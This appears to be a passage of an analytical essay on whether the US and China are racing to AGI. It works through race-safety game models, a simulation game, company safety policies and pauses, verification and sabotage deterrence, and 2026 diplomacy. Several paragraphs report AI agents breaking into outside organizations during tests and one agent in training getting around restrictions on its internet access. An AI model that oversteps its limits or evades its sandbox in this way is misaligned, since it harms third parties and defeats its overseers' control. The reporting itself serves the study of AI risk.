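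World opinion does not clearly favour either the United States or China. In Gallup polling, more people worldwide disapprove of each country than approve. Gallup did not ask who should control AGI, and people's opinions of a country can change with its president. Many more people probably want to move from China to the United States than the other way, but this may reflect wealth more than freedom. Large numbers of Filipinos work in Saudi Arabia, for example, even though it has the same freedom score as China.

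Foreigners also can't assume that American rights would protect them. Anthropic said it would not let its AI carry out mass domestic surveillance. A Russian emigrant pointed out that this left everyone outside the United States unprotected, and some Americans replied that foreigners should be more comfortable with American surveillance. Whichever country won, foreigners would depend on a government they couldn't vote for. Someone in Taiwan might still have good reason to prefer the United States, and someone whose family lived through the killings in Indonesia might have good reason to trust neither country.

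## Whether racing lowers safety

People who think it matters enormously which country builds AGI first have the strongest reason to race for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who races must be willing to give up some safety for speed, and much of their case against racing depends on this. How much safety a developer would give up is less obvious, since it depends on how close its rivals are, how much time skipping precautions would save, and how badly it wants to avoid losing.

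### How enmity makes a leader cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed this problem with a simple model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

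Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the team thinks it matters who wins. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. In the first section's example, a safe American victory was worth 100 and a safe Chinese one 60, which is an enmity of 0.4.

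Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D* (Armstrong and colleagues write ∆). Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so if the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower can catch up by choosing a safety level 0.2 below the leader's.

If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The follower then has two options:

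- overtake the leader, which is worth almost *s* − *D*, its own chance of avoiding disaster;
- let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better for the follower if *s* − *D* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to choose a lower level, because it is already winning.

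Suppose *D* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. If the leader chose 0.4, both options would be worth about 0.2, so the follower would gain nothing by overtaking. The table gives the results for the same lead and different levels of enmity.

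| Enmity (*e*) | Value of a rival's safe victory | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the danger changes only with how much the teams care about who wins. If American and Chinese leaders both came to believe that the winner would control the world's future, their enmity would rise, and a race between them would become more dangerous even if neither country's AI had improved.

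Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. The leader cuts corners because the follower fears its victory. A leading American team could therefore be safer if the Chinese government had less to fear from its victory. This favours Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference, if Chinese leaders would believe it, over Amodei's hope of undermining authoritarian rule.

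The model also supports the argument that a large lead can make AI safer. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more can take every precaution.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much speed a real developer would gain by dropping its precautions. The model also assumes that each team knows how dangerous its AI is. A team that underestimated the danger would take larger risks than the model predicts.

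### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues then suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, differences in capability are usually large too, and teams gain relatively little by skipping precautions. They compare three situations. In one, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows them all. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

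| µ and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their positions, because a team that can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result has less reason to cut them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader takes risks when a rival is nearly as capable. Which of these two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous depends on both µ and the enmity between the teams.

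In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest situation, because researchers knew what resources they had but nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. That is less true now that companies compare their models on public tests. But they still keep some of their best models secret, so the current situation falls between the second and third columns.

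More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when everyone knows everything. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the same increase in teams lowers the chance from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Jeffrey Ding is therefore right that more competitors can reduce the danger, but this happens only in a special case. Armstrong and colleagues generally recommend encouraging teams to merge.

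### Luck and desperate followers

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the country with the lower score win sometimes. A country's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *g*)), where *g* is how far its score exceeds its rival's and *m* is how decisive small differences are. A country whose score is 0.1 higher has about a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and 99% when *m* is 50.

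Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because cutting corners then improves a country's chance of winning much more. A country that learns its rival's capability may compete less if the two are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is lower and luck matters more.

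The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of not knowing how advanced a rival is. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An American government that overestimated China's progress toward AGI could rush in the same way.

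Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The greater the loser's share of the danger, the less safe the race becomes, because each country bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. This version is closer to what has happened with AI so far, because AI systems have attacked real organizations while companies were still testing them, long before anyone had won the race.

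*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, extends the original model over time. Two countries gradually learn to make a technology more powerful and safer. At each stage, a country can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. As in the original model, higher enmity either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged.

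Making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with one leader, one follower and an enmity of 0.3, both countries use their most powerful versions immediately if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower waits until it has caught up. Above 20%, the leader waits too. An improvement that lowered the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would lead both countries to stop waiting, and the total danger would rise.

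This complicates the proposal by Rendall and colleagues to share alignment methods with a rival. A partial solution to alignment could encourage a cautious rival to deploy a system it had been afraid to use. The problem is smaller when enmity is high, because both countries may already be willing to use their most powerful systems, and making those systems safer would then reduce the danger.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a follower with little ability, or only moderate enmity, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may use the technology while still behind, because it has no other good chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare such a follower to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. If the follower draws level, it becomes more careful.

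In the Armstrong model, a larger lead always makes the winner safer. If Stafford and colleagues are right, a moderate lead could be worse than none. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which might discourage China from competing or make it desperate. Which happens depends on how much China could still achieve with a less advanced system, and we can't learn that from either model.

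### Simulated races

The teams in these models calculate perfectly, unlike real people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did in 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Players take the roles of the US and Chinese governments and of leading AI companies. They divide their research between making AI more capable and making it safer, and they can spy, negotiate or go to war. A team that deploys the most advanced AI in the game, roughly equivalent to AGI, usually has to roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

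In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the choice of delaying for safety. No team ever chose to delay. Players acting as companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into capability and looked for missing safety methods only at the end. In quite a few games, the country that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

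Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish races between companies, between government-backed companies, and directly between governments. In most games, governments backed competing companies, and in a large minority, governments competed directly. Players usually portrayed companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of a game. Those who played China took safety at least as seriously as those who played the United States, and when China won, it had often reduced the danger from its AI as much as possible.

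The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and are strongly committed to Western values, but their enmity, as the term is used in the Armstrong model, fell over years of these games. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied largely on the facilitators' memories, with written records for only 17 games. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so their portrayal of China may reflect what Westerners imagine. Players also faced no real harm if they gambled and lost. Teams often reached the most advanced AI only on the final turn, when they could gain little by waiting. The refusals to delay are still striking, because many of the players already knew about AI safety and were not under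 real commercial pressure.

### What companies promised, and what they did

In the models, a developer takes fewer precautions if a close rival might overtake it. AI companies have written exceptions for rivals' behavior into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar exception.

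The reasoning is that once someone has released a dangerous system, a second one adds little danger. This might be true of a system that helps criminals, since they could already use the first one. The argument is less convincing for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system might escape separately. The exceptions also make every company's safeguards depend partly on the least careful company, which could be American or Chinese.

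Anthropic weakened its policy further in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the Armstrong model, in which a leader can take full safety precautions and still win only if it is far enough ahead.

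Rivalry between companies explains this change better than rivalry between countries. Three months later, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, while several American companies were much closer to one another. If China had been its only competitor, Anthropic could have paused for a few weeks without losing its lead. But Anthropic does worry about China, and keeping a promise to pause for as long as necessary could have used up that lead.

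The companies then began to pause some work anyway. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had discovered that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

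OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

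The accidents are a better explanation for the companies' pauses than either kind of rivalry, since both kinds gave the companies reasons to continue. The accidents harmed or threatened outsiders and attracted the attention of governments, so continuing had become bad for the companies as well as dangerous. Real developers have therefore been more cautious than the players in Intelligence Rising. However, the players were deciding whether to give up the final prize, while OpenAI was delaying one product among many.

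Rivalry between companies may still have limited how much they slowed down. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run and two days after Anthropic released a new model. The timing doesn't prove competition caused the release, and OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities. But competitors did not stop when OpenAI did, and Anthropic launched another model on 22 September, two days after the incident that OpenAI said had led to its second pause.

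China probably had little influence on these decisions. If Chinese companies were several months behind American ones, a two-week pause would not have let them take the lead. Rivalry with China matters more in Washington, where President Trump gave it as a reason not to slow down. This makes a law that would slow all the American companies together less likely.

The pauses are also weak evidence about whether competition had already lowered safety. A company in less of a hurry might have noticed the faults in its tests before its agents attacked anyone. But the companies were testing new kinds of systems, and might have made the same mistakes without any rivals. To find out, we would need to compare them with similar companies that were not competing, but none exist.

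### Whether safety costs enough to matter

Scott Alexander thinks safety measures cost too little to affect the race between countries. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, he starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years.

He then estimates the cost of the AI safety laws that American legislators have been discussing. These mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. A future model might cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add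 about 0.1% to the cost.

People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delays would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and technology that reveals where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next. With the resulting 2%, if the United States could have trained a model ten times larger than China's, it could instead train one about 9.8 times larger.

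If ten times the computing power saves one to two years, and smaller differences have proportionate effects, then 2% more saves about three to six days. Chinese companies could not overtake American ones by saving a few days, even if the American lead were only two or three months, as Graylin estimates.

Alexander compares these costs with the effects of chip sales. He cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce the US lead to about twice as much. He notes that some officials who oppose safety rules because of China have also supported such sales. President Trump has since approved sales of one advanced chip. If politicians mainly feared losing to China, we would expect them to worry much more about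 chips than about safety tests.

Some safety measures might even help the United States stay ahead. Better security would stop Chinese spies from stealing models and dangerous models from escaping. Technology that tracks chips could help prevent smuggling. Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and AGI might require very different ones.

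Alexander admits that his estimates could be ten times too low. If the total cost were 20% instead of 2%, the delay would be about one to two months, which could use up most of Graylin's estimated lead. He also accepts that other kinds of regulation could be more harmful. Under a Colorado law, for example, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions would have to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks this could slow AI adoption, where he expects China to compete most strongly.

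A more serious problem is that complying with the proposed laws might not make AGI safe. The laws would require companies to look for certain dangers and report them, but would not guarantee that anyone knew how to remove them. If researchers discovered that a system was deceiving them, finding the cause might take months, which is longer than the entire delay in Alexander's estimate. Even OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer was longer than that delay, although it affected only part of the company's work.

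Whether racing lowers safety therefore depends on which precautions are necessary. In the Armstrong model, the lead matters only relative to the time a developer could save by dropping its precautions. Suppose the leading country is two months ahead. If the precautions take six days, its lead is ten times the time the follower could save by skipping them, so it can take them all. If they take six months, the lead is only a third of that time (*D* = 1/3), and with an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is 67%. Alexander makes a good case that the United States can adopt the safety laws under discussion without losing its lead. He does not show that it could keep its lead if it stopped for as long as it might take to solve a difficult alignment problem, and he notes that most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

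Even a six-day delay would use up most of a company's lead if its nearest American rival were only a week behind, unless a law imposed the same delay on both.

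## Whether rivals are racing and could agree to stop

A country loses much less by pausing for a long time to solve an alignment problem if its rival pauses too. Whether two rivals could arrange a joint pause depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes and what each believes the other is doing.

### Why the form of the game matters

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back. The original payoffs, listed in the table under "No added danger", leave out much of the danger. Suppose racing adds a risk of war or loss of control that lowers each country's payoff by 2 points, whether one country races or both do. The middle column shows country A's payoffs after this reduction. The last column subtracts 5 points if both race, because two hurried projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one.

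| What the countries do | No added danger | Danger costs 2 | Danger costs 2 with one racer, 5 with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 | −3 |

In the middle column, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A gets 0 by racing and −2 by holding back, so it races as well. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face over superintelligence. In the last column, A does better by holding back whatever B does, and neither country needs a treaty.

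In a trust dilemma, a country's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. With the payoffs in the middle column, A should hold back only if it puts that chance below one in three. If the danger took away 4 points instead of 2, A could hold back even if it thought the chance was as high as 60%. Governments that see more danger in AI therefore need less trust in each other to hold back.

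An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma must also punish cheating heavily enough to outweigh the gain from it, whereas in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to show the other that it is holding back.

### RAND's model of acceleration

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each of these games applies. In their model, two identical countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a benefit, *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later.

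If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control and conflict.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, and loses *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, all invented numbers, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high cost.

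| The country's choice | *c* = 10, rival at baseline | *c* = 10, rival accelerates | *c* = 30, rival at baseline | *c* = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 they would get if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, each country does best by matching its rival. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

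Safety research that cut the penalty for accelerating from 30 to 10 would therefore also remove each country's reason to hold back when its rival did. Stafford and colleagues found something similar in their model of partly safe technologies.

One government's estimate of the cost can also determine what both do. If China puts the cost at 30 and the United States puts it at 10, the United States accelerates whatever China does. China would prefer restraint on both sides, but it accelerates too if it expects the Americans to. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both governments see the same benefits and risks, though they acknowledge that real governments may not.

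In their model, if one side accelerates, the other's best reply is always to accelerate too, however high the cost, because the model assumes that a second hurried project adds no danger beyond that of the first. They suggest relaxing that assumption in future work, and the last column of the earlier table shows why the assumption matters.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other accelerating. A country that cheats has an advantage only until its rival notices, but it still runs the added danger of accelerating.

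The example with a cost of 10 shows how well this threat can deter cheating. Assume that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and that until it does, both paces bring the same ordinary profits. A country that cheats for one round before its rival notices has an expected gain of 10% of 20, or 2, which is far less than the cost of 10. If nobody notices for seven rounds, AGI has about a 52% chance of arriving in that time, and the expected gain rises to 10.4, slightly more than the cost. Inspectors have less time to catch cheating as AGI gets closer. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheated unnoticed for one round would break even.

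Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries can show restraint if each can detect cheating quickly. The weakest assumption here may be that governments choose the pace of AI development, since in the United States companies have mostly chosen it so far.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

China wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, though it set no date for AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior policy body, called on officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against risks. The Chinese phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or the much less ambitious "general-purpose AI".

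Later policy has concentrated on putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could pursue these targets without any interest in a decisive strategic advantage.

The strongest evidence that China is racing to AGI comes from companies and some advisers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone further and spoken of superintelligence. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Zhu Songchun, who directs a general AI institute in Beijing and sits on China's national political advisory body, proposed in 2023 that the country treat AGI like the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which produced China's first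 nuclear weapons and satellite. His proposal closely resembles the American one for a new Manhattan Project.

Other prominent Chinese scientists have urged caution. Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing in 2024 to call for international limits on dangerous AI, including systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Advisers in both countries disagree, and it is hard to know whose advice China's leaders listen to.

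The Chinese government's spending suggests that it values independence from foreign suppliers more than speed. A national fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, while a national AI fund started the following year with 60 billion. China has also been slow to buy the American chips it is allowed to have. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 while China tried to build its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

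A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably buy every good chip it could. But a government preparing for a long contest could refuse foreign chips to avoid depending on a supplier that can cut it off. China has reason to fear that dependence. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again and included the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

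This evidence best supports the view that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and that their government wants them to keep up but has not put speed ahead of its other aims. It is a weaker guide to what China will do next. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. China's leaders could also keep a decision to race secret, at least for a time.

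A Chinese analyst applying the same test to the United States would find more to worry about. The American government has titled its official AI plan "Winning the Race", restricted China's access to chips and stated under the president's name that the winner takes everything. It has not created a government AGI project, but that might do little to reassure a cautious analyst in Beijing.

### How talk of a race can start one

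In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that merely describing AI development as a race can do harm, apart from the dangers of actually racing or of someone winning. The description encourages governments to see safety rules as a handicap and foreign researchers as opponents, and it can persuade a rival to start racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended presenting AI as a shared project, with benefits and risks for every country.

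In the trust dilemma, this could happen without any change in either country's technology or aims. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a country holds back if it thinks its rival has a 25% chance of racing, but races if it thinks the chance is 40%. A few speeches could raise its estimate that much, and its decision to race would then give its rival real evidence of a race.

The original Manhattan Project began partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. But the American project continued, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. A race may continue even after the belief that started it turns out to be false, because by then the project has its own staff, money and military uses.

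In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence. Many of those who say it is racing benefit from the claim. It helps AI companies argue against regulation, as Abiri documents, and helps officials justify spending and export controls. But Aschenbrenner and others seem sincerely worried, and a claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it.

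Changing how leaders talk about a race would not remove the competition. Chinese leaders can see export controls and data centres for themselves, and would probably give them more weight than an American speech. Race talk seems most dangerous where governments have ambiguous evidence, as they do about each other's long-term plans.

### Agreements that both sides can check

Katzke and Futerman argue that countries can avoid a race by setting up a verification regime to confirm that neither side has a superintelligence project. They think this is feasible because such a project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Arms control has worked best in these conditions. For example, inspectors can count missiles without interfering with commerce.

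But Katzke and Futerman's description fits a secret military project much better than it fits today's most capable AI systems. Companies train these systems in commercial data centres and sell access to them. If superintelligence develops out of these products, an inspector may struggle to tell where ordinary AI ends and a forbidden project begins.

Inspectors could look for large concentrations of chips instead. The most demanding training runs need huge buildings and a lot of electricity, which satellites can often detect. In a 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed other methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology.

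A fixed limit on chips would also become less useful over time. If better software keeps doubling the effective computing power of AI every six months, as Sytsma assumes, a country could repeat a training run three years later with one sixty-fourth of the original computing power, perhaps in an unmonitored building. The limit would have to fall as software improved, and the countries would have to agree on how fast.

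Inspections also create what Katzke and Futerman call the tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a data centre is harmless might learn how to copy its work or where to attack it. Devices that report only whether a site obeys the rules could help, but each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them.

Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which rivals recognized a common danger and restrained themselves. But the convention also shows how such agreements can fail. It opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, even though the United States had already given up its own. Aschenbrenner fears the same kind of deception over AGI.

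### Threatening sabotage

A country that can't trust an agreement might threaten to sabotage a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to try to stop any country that nears dominance through AI, first by spying and covertly disrupting its training runs, then by attacking its data centres if necessary.

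They think this threat already exists to some extent and that governments should make it more stable. Countries could build large data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and say in advance which projects they would attack and how. Each would then know that a bid for dominance would probably fail.

The threat of sabotage could change a prisoner's dilemma even if the countries did not trust each other. In the first table, a country gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if both show restraint. If successful sabotage would reduce its payoff to 0, restraint would be better when the chance of successful sabotage was above 25%.

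The main objection to sabotaging a rival's AI project is that a country would have to act on uncertain evidence before anyone had attacked it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, so a country can wait for it and then retaliate, but no one can be as sure that a particular training run is about to produce superintelligence. The country might act too early and attack an ordinary business, or act too late to accomplish anything. The developer can also keep copies of its model and restart the work elsewhere, so the saboteur may need to attack repeatedly.

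The threat of sabotage might also make monitoring harder, because it gives each country a reason to hide and disperse its projects. If sabotage failed, the saboteur would have to choose between accepting defeat and risking a larger war. Inspections would make the proposal work better by reducing the chance of a mistaken attack, but countries willing to accept inspections would have less need to threaten each other.

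### Slowing down alone

A country could also slow down first and invite its rival to follow. President John F. Kennedy did this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such tests. Kennedy's offer carried little risk because other countries could detect an atmospheric test and the United States could resume testing.

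Restraint in AI could also slow the rival directly. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, they will have less to copy when American companies release fewer. The main objection is that China can also do original research. If Graylin is right that China is only two or three months behind, a six-month American pause could give it the lead.

A leader could limit this risk by making a small concession, and making more only if the rival reciprocated. A two-week pause would set the leader back much less than a six-month one, and could at least test the rival's intentions. But it would also give safety researchers only two weeks, and the rival might not notice or believe it. We can't infer from OpenAI's pauses in 2026 how China would respond, since OpenAI paused after accidents and other American companies carried on.

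### The calls to slow down in 2026

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slower pace in July 2026. Amodei took up the phrase in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

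This was the easiest step because neither company had to wait for the other. The second step would slow development more, but a company that took it alone could lose customers to its rivals. The third step would need China's agreement.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Associated Press reports that the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It might help companies discover dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't set a common pace for developing AI.

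The calls continued in November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He asked researchers to depart from their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, though he also said that "we have to be careful".

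### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the US and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two sides and agreed to create a channel for reporting major AI incidents.

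Trump and Xi adopted the plan when they met in Washington later that month. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the announcement did not specify when the incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each country would have to disclose.

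In VOA's earlier report, Paul Triolo suggested one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal. If one government had no way to explain such an accident, the other might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Triolo said each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

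The channel could therefore reduce the chance of war even if both countries kept racing. Other parts of the dialogue might affect the race itself. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (described in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If officials tested models in similar ways, they might reach similar views of the danger, which is a condition for cooperation in the RAND model.

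Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This sounds broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

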